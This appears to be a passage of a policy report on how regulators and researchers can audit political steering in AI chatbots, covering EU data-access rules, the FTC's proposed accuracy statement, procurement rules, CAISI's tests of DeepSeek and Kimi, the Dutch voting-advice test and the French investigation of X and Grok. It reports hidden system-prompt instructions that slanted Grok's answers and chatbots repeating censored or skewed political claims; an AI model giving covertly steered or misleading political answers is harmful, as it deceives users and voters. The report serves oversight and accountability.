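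Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described the existing ones as highly superficial. The catalogues don't limit what researchers can ask for, so the team could request prompts that OpenAI had left out of its catalogue. Test results showing that ChatGPT's citations had shifted on a particular date would strengthen the team's application. The team could then ask for a few weeks of prompts instead of a full history, which would make the request easier to justify as necessary.

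OpenAI could object that the ranking rules would help website owners push their pages into ChatGPT's answers, or that the prompts would help people get around its safeguards. The regulator could respond by letting the team read the rules and prompts without taking copies. If OpenAI said it no longer had the April prompts, the regulator could check whether they were really missing, but it couldn't recover them if the company had deleted them.

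If the team applied at the start of May, the regulator's answer would be due in late August. A dispute that went through every stage would last until about January 2028. The team might learn what had happened, but far too late for voters to consider it.

Under the DSA, only the Commission could demand the internal messages about a change or question OpenAI's staff during an inspection. Researchers might therefore use their rights to uncover an instruction, but getting evidence of who ordered it and why would probably require a Commission investigation. Researchers can send the Commission their findings but can't make it open a case.

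### What confidentiality protects, and how to work around it

Some of the information auditors want is sensitive for good reasons. Competitors could copy a company's ranking rules, and attackers could study its filters to find gaps. Users' conversations need the most protection. EU data protection law has special rules for information about people's political opinions, and the conversations most useful to a political audit contain a lot of this information.

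A company's grounds for confidentiality are stronger for some information than for other information. System prompts and ranking rules usually contain no user information, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them. The claim that a prompt is a trade secret is also weaker when a competitor such as Anthropic publishes its own. X's confidentiality claims were similarly weakened because it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month.

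Regulators can require researchers to work in a secure environment, where they can analyze the data but not take it away. The operator must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access, and provide enough computing power. The company can't restrict which analytical software the researchers use. Either the company or a third party can run the environment, but a third party would be better for a political audit because access records can reveal which subjects the researchers find suspicious.

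Researchers can answer some questions with totals alone. AlgorithmWatch, for example, could answer much of its question about Google from the number of searches that led to a click, without seeing anyone's search history. In a separate case under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission decided in July 2026 how Google must share anonymized search data with competitors. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* includes AI chatbots with search functions among the possible recipients. Google's competitors may therefore receive search data before any vetted researcher does.

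But totals can hide a short intervention. Suppose that ChatGPT normally cites a certain group of partisan sites in 10% of its political answers, and a new instruction raises this to 20% for three days in a 30-day month. If the number of answers is the same each day, the monthly figure would be:

(27 × 10% + 3 × 20%) / 30 = 11%

A researcher who received only the monthly figure would probably miss the change, which daily figures would make obvious. Even daily totals can be too coarse, because the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior in July 2025 were active for 16 hours.

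Auditors can also write two versions of a report, a complete one for the regulator and a shorter one for the public. The DSA already uses this approach for paid audits. A company that removes confidential information from the published report must send the full text to the Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for the removals. Officials can then check what was removed, but the public has to trust their judgment.

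Readers have to take less on trust when redactions are narrow. If a prompt contained both a security rule and an instruction about a political party, the auditor could remove the security rule, publish the political instruction and its dates, and state what kind of text was missing and why. It could also say whether it agreed with the omission, as METR is allowed to do at Anthropic.

OpenAI could also publish a digital fingerprint of each system prompt on the day it took effect. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one word produces a different code. Researchers who later read the prompt in a secure room could confirm that nobody had edited it since. They would still need other evidence, such as server logs, to confirm that OpenAI had used only that prompt.

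### When people dispute the finding

Secrecy does the most damage when a finding is politically controversial. If researchers reported that a hidden instruction had disadvantaged one party but could not publish the instruction, that party's supporters would probably believe them and its opponents would ask for proof, but neither side could check. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect that contracts will prevent researchers from sharing the data outside their team, which would make it hard for other scientists to verify the results. A second team could use the regulator's published summary to request the same data, but would have to repeat the whole procedure.

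The Commission generally presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. It must publish a version of each decision, but first considers the rights of the parties named in it. Its decision against X became controversial when Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee posted a copy on 28 January 2026, before the Commission had published its own version. The Republicans said they had obtained the copy by subpoena, and called it "the EU's full secret censorship decision".

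The committee's report described the data researchers sought as "coveted" internal data, but that part of the case concerned posts that X already displayed. Redactions covered most of X's figures on applications but left the 4.7% acceptance rate visible. Marsh and Seiling could not tell whether X or the committee had made the redactions.

Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) report in *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on 'rigid' evidence rules* that X also complained about secrecy, arguing that the Commission's strict controls on access to the evidence, including limits on quoting documents, had undermined X's defense. If the Commission had published a redacted decision along with the fine and explained each redaction, the public could have read its reasoning before the Commission's opponents characterized it.

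## Federal and state authorities in the United States

No American law gives researchers or paid auditors rights like those in the DSA. Public authorities rely on more general powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can investigate deceptive business practices, and federal agencies can set conditions on the AI models they buy. Authorities can use these powers to obtain internal records that outside researchers never see, but the First Amendment restricts what the government may do about any political slant it finds.

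### The FTC's proposal

On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement that would treat some ideological steering as consumer deception. The FTC (2026) said that companies that distort their systems' outputs "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives" could be violating Section 5 of the FTC Act. President Trump had ordered such a statement in Executive Order 14365 in December 2025.

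The FTC took comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would not bind anyone. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, as the law firm BCLP points out in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), so the FTC would still have to persuade a court in an actual case.

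The FTC reasons that AI companies, by marketing their products as tools for solving problems, imply that the products aim for the best answer the technology allows. Consumers therefore expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue another objective violates that expectation. The FTC's example, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

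The proposal exempts hallucinations, the false statements caused by models' technical limitations, although a company could still face enforcement for misrepresenting how often they occur. The FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices, so its theory covers steering but not an unintended lean. The left-leaning quiz scores that outside researchers have published would therefore not prove a violation.

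### What the FTC would have to prove

Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) gives the most detailed analysis of how the proposal meets this test. Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, agrees that companies shouldn't mislead consumers about what an AI system is designed to do, but thinks the FTC has assumed much of what it would need to prove.

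For the first element, the FTC would need the company's advertisements and other public statements. An explicit promise is the easiest to use. In an earlier case, the FTC accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when a test had put the figure at 53%. The proposal instead relies heavily on slogans, such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Sayyed considers much of this language puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that consumers don't take literally. He also objects that the FTC infers a single industry-wide promise from different companies' slogans.

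If a promise is only implied and isn't clear from the advertisement, the FTC needs evidence of how consumers understood it. One kind is a copy test, in which people see an advertisement and answer questions about its message. Suppose 60% of people who saw a chatbot's real advertisement thought it promised answers free of hidden political instructions, compared with 45% of those who saw a version without the disputed slogan. The slogan would account for only the 15-point difference, because 45% saw the promise even without it.

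That existing belief matters for the second element, since a company can also deceive people by leaving out something they would expect to be told. The FTC cites a finding that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this finding shows that people rely on chatbots but doesn't show what they believe about how companies train them. The FTC also accepts that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. The agency would need a survey asking people which objectives they expect, probably a separate one for each product.

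The FTC would also have to show that the product differed from what consumers expected. An audit could use paired prompts to show that the model treated two parties differently, and dated system prompts or training guidelines to show that the company had designed it to do so. Sayyed agrees with the FTC that motive is irrelevant to deception, so a company couldn't defend a hidden instruction by claiming that it had only wanted to avoid controversy.

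For the third element, the law presumes that explicit claims and claims about central characteristics, such as performance or safety, are material. For other implied claims, the FTC's 1983 policy calls for special caution. Sayyed thinks that consumers may well care about a hidden agenda, but that the FTC should have to prove they do, particularly if the steering affects only a few contested subjects. A company might show that its customers mostly use the chatbot to write code and would have paid for it anyway.

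Sayyed adds that the FTC usually leaves inexpensive products alone if customers buy them often and can easily judge their quality, because sellers who make false claims lose business to competitors. This is a weak defense for hidden steering because users may never notice that a chatbot omits one party's best argument, even if they can easily tell when it writes bad code.

The proposal offers thin evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts. According to Sayyed, its main factual support is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The changes to Grok in July 2025 would be a better-documented test case.

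### What disclosure would cure

A company could avoid liability by telling consumers what its model is designed to do. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what consumers expect. The FTC would not accept a line buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The firm notes that the proposal does not specify what companies must disclose, where, or how often.

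A chatbot that openly presents itself as conservative or progressive would probably meet this standard, but a system prompt on GitHub probably wouldn't, because few users would see it. Under the FTC's theory, xAI could therefore have published the instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased and still have misled people who knew only the slogan about truth-seeking. An auditor would find the GitHub page far more useful than a general notice in the app, because it contains the actual instruction.

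Requiring a company to publish its system prompt also raises fewer constitutional problems than requiring it to describe its ideology. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can often require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", but a statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two advocacy groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposes the FTC's proposal but suggests that a law requiring companies to disclose their system prompts might survive a challenge. The prompt already exists, so the company would not have to take a position on whether it is biased. The groups cite a survey by Neumann and colleagues in which 89% of participants supported at least some disclosure of system prompts.

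### How the FTC could get the records

The FTC's usual tool for investigating a suspected violation is a civil investigative demand. Like a subpoena, it can require a company to produce documents, answer written questions and provide testimony. The FTC could demand the prompt history, the guidelines for raters, and messages about why someone changed an instruction. If the company refused, the FTC could ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company could argue that the demand was too broad or violated its rights.

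Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency study an industry by ordering companies to file special reports, even when it suspects no particular company of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Sayyed recommends a similar study of what AI companies promise, what consumers expect, and whether the suspected steering happens. This would be a sensible first step, though it might be slow. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to report on their data practices, and it did not publish its findings until September 2024.

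The FTC has recently investigated AI companies for other reasons. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cites a senior official who described an industry-wide investigation of possible dangers to consumers. The agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Curi's *Scoop* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) connects the subpoenas to safety incidents rather than politics. The investigation also covers the evaluator METR, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026). The government may therefore also seek records from an evaluator that a company gives access.

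The FTC generally keeps the evidence it collects in an investigation confidential. If a case settles, the agency publishes its complaint and the company's obligations, but not the documents behind them. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can obtain an order that lasts for many years, with fines for breaking it. Some of its privacy settlements also require regular assessments by an outside firm. A settlement over political steering could require them too, and the assessor could check the live system prompt against the company's public statements.

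### What *Moody v. NetChoice* means for chatbots

Several objections to the proposal rest on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media platforms moderate content, partly because lawmakers believed the platforms were suppressing conservatives. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained why Texas could not require Facebook and YouTube to carry unwanted posts in their main feeds.

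The majority reasoned that a platform creates its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its standards, much as a newspaper does when its editors choose what to print. A state's dislike of the resulting mix doesn't justify interfering with those choices. The Court wrote that government may not "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression" or "un-bias" what it considers biased. Government can still promote a variety of views by other means, such as enforcing competition law.

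The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) *AI Policy Statement* (2026) applies this reasoning to chatbots. It compares OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out what ChatGPT should refuse and which kinds of sources it should rely on, to a platform's moderation rules. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that a useful model has no neutral original version that the FTC could tell a developer to restore. A model needs fine-tuning to be useful, and that depends on people's judgments about which answers are better.

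*Moody* did not settle whether this reasoning covers AI. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply none of the platform's own standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to a language model. Sayyed therefore treats the status of AI training as an open question that may depend on the application.

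If courts ask Barrett's question, an unintended lean that a model picked up from web pages may have weak protection as the company's speech, because it reflects no clear human choice. A system prompt in which an executive tells the model to favor one party looks much more like an editor's decision. The FTC's theory is aimed at these deliberate choices, for which a company's First Amendment claim is likely to be strongest. Users also have their own right to receive information, which doesn't depend on whether the model or its developer is speaking.

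### The FTC's answer, and a narrower case

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably respond that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, not editorial judgment. Under that reasoning, a company can program its chatbot to favor a political party but can't sell it as impartial. Some commenters share the FTC's broader concern. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the integrity of AI systems a consumer protection issue because Americans increasingly get their information through them.

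TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues in *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) that the FTC can't check whether a chatbot is as objective as advertised without judging its answers. It cites a 2004 petition asking the FTC to investigate Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined because the agency couldn't assess the petition "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". Encyclopedias have also promised for more than a century to be free of bias, without the FTC checking their articles.

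The precedents leave the FTC some room. Szóka and colleagues describe *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2021), which concerned a book of advice on diabetes. The court refused to judge whether the book's medical claims had scientific support, but it found two misrepresentations in the advertising that the FTC could act on. The publisher's right to print its opinions did not protect false statements about the book.

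A similar line would work for chatbots if the FTC limited itself to statements it could check without judging anyone's politics. Sayyed suggests asking whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources the company named, or avoided data the company said it would avoid. For example, a company might announce that its system prompt contains no instructions about political parties. If the FTC found such an instruction, it could prove the statement false by producing the prompt, without having to define what a neutral answer is. But a company could avoid such a case by promising nothing specific.

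Szóka and colleagues also dispute the FTC's view that motive is irrelevant. They argue that speech isn't commercial without an economic motive, so the agency has no authority over a company that only wants to shape opinion. This seems right for the chatbot's answers but less so for advertisements for it, because a company advertising a subscription has an economic motive for doing so, whatever its reasons for steering the product.

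### Vagueness, one-sidedness and lack of authority

The proposal doesn't define "accuracy" or "ideological objectives". The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line "may be difficult to draw", but says that forcing a system to put a single ideological objective above everything else would cross it. Few companies would do anything so extreme. The instructions that changed Grok's answers, for instance, were a few lines in a longer prompt. Accuracy is also a poor standard for many political requests because, as Sayyed observes, there is no single best persuasive essay or best judgment on a contested historical question.

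The examples are politically one-sided. They include "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts cybersecurity restrictions and refusals to produce legally unprotected content. Sayyed thinks the exemptions may be good policy but finds no basis for them in deception law, since a hidden safety rule also diverts the answer from what the user asked for. He would apply the same test to every undisclosed objective and require evidence that consumers expected something else.

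The advocacy group Free Press calls the proposal viewpoint discrimination. In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) argue that undefined terms would let the FTC target views it dislikes, and that companies might be unable to challenge its judgment until it took formal action. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later administration could use the same theory against models' answers on climate science or vaccines. They consider the proposal a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. The document is not binding, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that had only sent booksellers advisory notices backed by the threat of prosecution.

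The FTC's authority is a partly separate issue from free speech. To make a general rule for the industry, the FTC must follow a long procedure set by Congress, with hearings and court review, and a policy statement can't replace that. Courts would also interpret Section 5 for themselves, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The FTC can already bring a case against one company for a false statement, and both limits would matter less there.

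The critics mainly object to an agency deciding both what is true and which departures from the truth are ideological. They don't oppose audits as such. Free Press recommends transparency and auditing as better solutions, and the ACLU wants the FTC to keep acting against false advertising by AI companies.

### Colorado's law

The FTC also claims that federal law implicitly preempts any state law that requires deception, meaning that the state law has no force. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 and replaced it with a revised version in 2026. The original required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. The FTC argues that the revised law could still pressure developers into changing accurate outputs to avoid liability. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that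 even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could put a company in conflict with Section 5.

An obvious weakness in the argument is that the FTC says disclosure prevents deception, so a company could obey Colorado's law and tell its customers that it had. Sayyed concludes that the two laws don't conflict. The ACLU adds that discrimination in hiring or lending is conduct, which states can regulate, and that consumers may reasonably expect an AI system to obey the law. Courts decide for themselves whether federal law preempts state law, and under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) they give little weight to an agency's bare assertion that it does.

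A state law can also be invalid because it obstructs the purpose of a federal one. Arnold & Porter mention that the FTC might reply that Colorado's law does this by encouraging changes that companies would find hard to disclose fully. But the dispute has little to do with chatbots' politics, since it concerns discrimination by tools such as hiring software, which need not express a view on anything. A company could also steer a chatbot toward a party without affecting anyone's job application.

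### The government as a buyer

The government has more freedom when it chooses products for its own use. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should be "truth-seeking", which means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. They should also have "ideological neutrality", which means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples of objectionable ideas include "critical race theory" and "systemic racism".

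Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the order may be lawful for the government's own purchases, but they oppose applying its ideas to products sold to the public. The order lets vendors comply by disclosing ideological judgments, for example by sharing the system prompt, so a vendor can qualify without proving that its model has no lean.

In memo M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, a vendor must provide an acceptable-use policy, model documentation, user guidance, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including information about training, system prompts, content filters and bias test results. The memo discourages them from demanding model weights.

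These documents could answer many of an auditor's questions, but they go to the purchasing agency, and neither the order nor the memo gives the public a right to see them. They also describe only the product the government buys, which may differ from the public version. xAI's business version of Grok, for example, lacked the editorial instructions that shaped the public one, so an agency could receive a full and honest account of its own chatbot and learn nothing about the version voters use.

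The memo also relies largely on what vendors report about themselves. Companies can submit bias scores based on their own questions and graders. An agency could check those scores by running paired prompts on the product before buying it and again after major updates. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause that would let the government test AI systems for bias itself. This would be closer to an audit than the current paperwork requirement, and a government agency would decide what counts as bias.

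The government can enforce the principles by ending a contract and charging the vendor for the cost of removing the model. Vendors that make false statements to get paid may also face lawsuits under the False Claims Act. No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract in 2026 because a model broke the neutrality principle. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that year was over the company's limits on military uses of Claude.

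### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws and can often demand documents before filing a lawsuit. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, used this authority to question Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about political bias. He objected to the results of a test in which someone asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to his letters, three chatbots ranked Donald Trump last and one refused to answer.

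Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting opinions as neutral facts. He asked for internal records on how they selected, suppressed or ranked information to produce particular answers. Such records could reveal steering, and outside researchers could not have required the companies to produce them.

The demands rested on weak evidence. The test consisted of one opinion question with no agreed answer. It couldn't show whether the chatbots treated presidents of the two parties differently, or whether they would give the same ranking again. The Verge also noted an apparent mistake in Bailey's letter, which counted Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that ranked Trump last. According to the published test, Copilot had declined to rank anyone.

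Bailey left office in September 2025 to become co-deputy director of the FBI. Neither he nor his successor appears to have published any findings or sued the companies over the rankings. The public therefore doesn't know what records the companies provided, if any, or whether those records contained political instructions. An attorney general has no blanket duty to report the result of an inquiry, so an accusation can persist with no evidence for or against it.

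In December 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other AI companies, worried that sycophantic and delusional answers could harm vulnerable users. Among other safeguards, they asked the companies to let independent auditors examine models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. These are better terms than Transluce or Apollo later received at OpenAI. The letter was not about politics and its requests were not binding, but attorneys general could write the same terms into a settlement, which a court could enforce.

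### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The federal government has also measured political content in AI models directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models and works with American AI companies through voluntary agreements. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

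CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Most of the 19 tests concerned abilities and security. In the political part, CAISI asked about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party promotes its own account of events, and measured how often the answers repeated claims that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models.

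CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the models on its own servers, so the result must reflect something in the models themselves rather than a filter or system prompt on DeepSeek's service. The Amazon-hosted copy of DeepSeek-R1 did not stand out in Arbabi and Kerschbaum's study, but they compared whole answers, while CAISI looked for particular claims. A model could repeat a few more false claims than its competitors without its answers looking unusual as a whole.

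The test does not show how the claims got into the weights. DeepSeek may have trained its models to repeat them, as Chinese rules on AI content would encourage, or the models may have learned them from censored Chinese websites. The four-to-one ratio is also a poor guide to how often a user would encounter such a claim, because a rise from 1% to 4% and one from 20% to 80% would both produce it. In either case, the percentages would apply only to questions that CAISI had chosen because they were sensitive.

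CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. An auditor who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro concentrated on the model's abilities.

Because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, CAISI could test their models without permission, and other researchers can run the same models to check its results. It can't get the same access to ChatGPT or Gemini unless their developers agree. CAISI also had a reason to find fault with the Chinese models, since its parent department was promoting American AI over Chinese competitors. It used American models as the standard of comparison, which can show where Chinese models differ from American ones but not any slant they share. CAISI has published no comparable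 test of whether American models repeat the American government's own disputed claims.

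## European authorities acting outside the Digital Services Act

Like CAISI, the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' political answers itself, but it chose chatbots that Dutch voters were already using. Since 2025, Paris prosecutors have been conducting a criminal investigation into X, which later came to include Grok. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the models themselves.

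### The Dutch test of voting advice

Eight days before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the authority warned that more and more voters were asking chatbots which party to choose, and that the advice was unreliable. Most people still did not plan to ask. In survey results published by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for political advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

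The Dutch authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral. It gave them simulated voter profiles and asked for voting advice. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that it used 200 typical profiles for each party in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) puts the total at 1,500. With 15 parties, 200 profiles each would make 3,000, so the 1,500 may cover only half of the test.

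The authority compared the advice with the results of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting guides. Voters answer about 30 questions, and the guides match their answers to the parties' published positions. A profile typical of one party has a known best match, so the authority could score the advice without deciding where the political center lies. Its simulated voters were probably more consistent than real ones, which should have made the task easier for the chatbots.

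The chatbots did badly anyway. In more than 56% of cases, their first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the authority's own announcement. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. If the profiles were spread evenly over the 15 parties, accurate advice would have put those two first much less often:

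2 / 15 ≈ 13%

Four other parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

The chatbots put the PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). An auditor who only averaged the advice on a left-right scale might therefore have called it fairly balanced. The distortion mostly hurt smaller parties and those near the center. The centrist D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, went on to win the most votes.

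### Distortion without intent

The Dutch authority blamed chatbots' training on data that nobody can verify and their use of web pages that may be wrong or out of date. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick the party that seems a "safe choice" for someone on the left or right, and may fail to tell similar parties apart. The two favored parties were also leading the polls. A chatbot that had processed a lot of text about them might name them too often to voters who asked for the closest match rather than the most popular party.

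The results fit this explanation better than they fit steering. Four companies made similar errors, and the errors helped two parties that oppose each other on most issues. Helping both parties would be a strange political goal for even one company, and all four would have had to share it.

However, the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often. This fairly new right-wing party had received less media coverage, so familiarity can't fully explain the recommendations. The authority had only black-box access, and van der Burgt acknowledged that neither it nor journalists could work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer. The absence of intent is therefore a sensible inference, but the authority could not confirm it. The inference is weakest for the chatbot that exceeded 80%, because a cause specific to one company, deliberate or not, would make that company's product stand out.

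### What the Dutch authority could ask for

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens mainly enforces data protection law. Since January 2023, it has also coordinated the Dutch regulators that supervise algorithms and AI. Its *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* (2025) describes this work as identifying broad risks and improving cooperation, with a focus on discrimination, arbitrariness and transparency. That role gave it a reason to study the voting advice chatbots give, but anyone could have sent the chatbots the same profiles.

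Data protection law includes strong powers, such as ordering a company to hand over information. Britain's privacy regulator used it to open formal investigations into X and xAI over their use of personal data in developing Grok, as PBS (2026) reported. But the law protects the personal data of real people, so it does not cover invented voters. The Irish authority would also normally take the lead on companies whose EU base is in Dublin.

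The Dutch authority could therefore only call on the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Van der Burgt wanted the chatbots to decline such requests, as they decline to help with improvised weapons. The authority tested five chatbots, now including Claude, before the municipal elections of March 2026. According to the technology company Beeble, fewer than 1% of their recommendations mentioned a specific local party, although such parties often win a significant share of the vote. The chatbots were evidently still recommending parties five months after the authority's appeal to the companies.

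A complete block would also deprive voters of explanations. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, points out that people who use a conventional voting guide may click at random on statements they don't understand, while a chatbot can explain them. He would prefer that voters ask about the parties instead of asking for a recommendation. Wahl.Chat, which a team of researchers built for Germany's 2025 election, works in roughly this way, answering from party manifestos and telling users when a party has not addressed their question. Its developer acknowledges that a determined user can still push it toward a biased answer.

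The Dutch government had no stronger remedy. In *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), a written exchange in parliament, the interior minister said that no Dutch body had the power to act against an unreliable AI voting aid, and that the government had so far stayed out of the matter to remain neutral in elections. He said he had begun talks with AI companies, partly because of the authority's findings, but did not name any change they had made. The exchange followed reports that AI voting aids had recommended parties that weren't standing. One of the aids, keus.nl, ran on Claude and went offline only because its creator withdrew it.

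### The French investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors have powers that the Dutch authority lacked. On 12 January 2025, the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports alleging that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference. One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, and the other from a senior cybersecurity official. Bothorel's complaints included a narrower range of voices on X, unexplained changes to the algorithm, and Musk's personal interventions in running the platform (Hendrix 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*).

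The Paris prosecutor's office made its own checks and took contributions from French researchers and public institutions. On 9 July, it referred the case to the national gendarmerie, according to its statement (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The suspected offenses were altering the operation of an automated data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, both as an organized group.

Prosecutors usually bring such charges against hackers who tamper with someone else's computers. X owns its recommender system and can generally decide how it ranks posts. To win, prosecutors would probably have to show that the system worked differently from how X had described it to users, or in a way the law forbids.

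According to X, investigators asked that same month for its recommendation algorithm and for real-time data about all users' posts. Experts could have used these to examine why the algorithm favored conservative posts, which Gauthier and colleagues could not do from outside. X refused. Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) dates the start of Musk's defiance of the French authorities to this request.

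In November 2025, prosecutors expanded the case to include French-language posts in which Grok had questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. In January 2026, after complaints from lawmakers, prosecutors added the sexual images of real people that Grok had been generating.

On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices with Europol, the EU's police agency, present (Parquet de Paris, 2026). According to the law firm DDG, they were looking for technical information about the ranking algorithms, material on Grok, and internal documents, among other things. A search doesn't require the company's cooperation, but most of X's engineers and records are in the United States. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory reports that American justice officials have refused to help.

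Prosecutors also invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to interviews on 20 April. Attendance was voluntary, as Bernama's *FRANCE OPENS JUDICIAL PROBE INTO MUSK AND X AFTER INTERVIEW NO-SHOW* (2026) notes, and neither came. On 6 May, prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The Parquet de Paris's list of suspected offenses now ranged from complicity in possessing child abuse images to Holocaust denial through Grok, and it still included the original accusation of altering a data-processing system.

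The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which would make them suspects in the case. If they ignored a summons, a warrant could have the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in late August, this time in a forthcoming book.

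Nearly two years after the first reports, the public doesn't know whether anyone altered X's algorithm for political ends. French criminal investigations are confidential, so prosecutors announce offenses and procedural steps but seldom evidence. A trial would make much of the evidence public, but it could stay confidential if the judges dropped the case. Because French law generally requires intent for offenses this serious, the judges have a reason to look for the internal messages that other auditors of steering can't get.

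### X's charge of political motive

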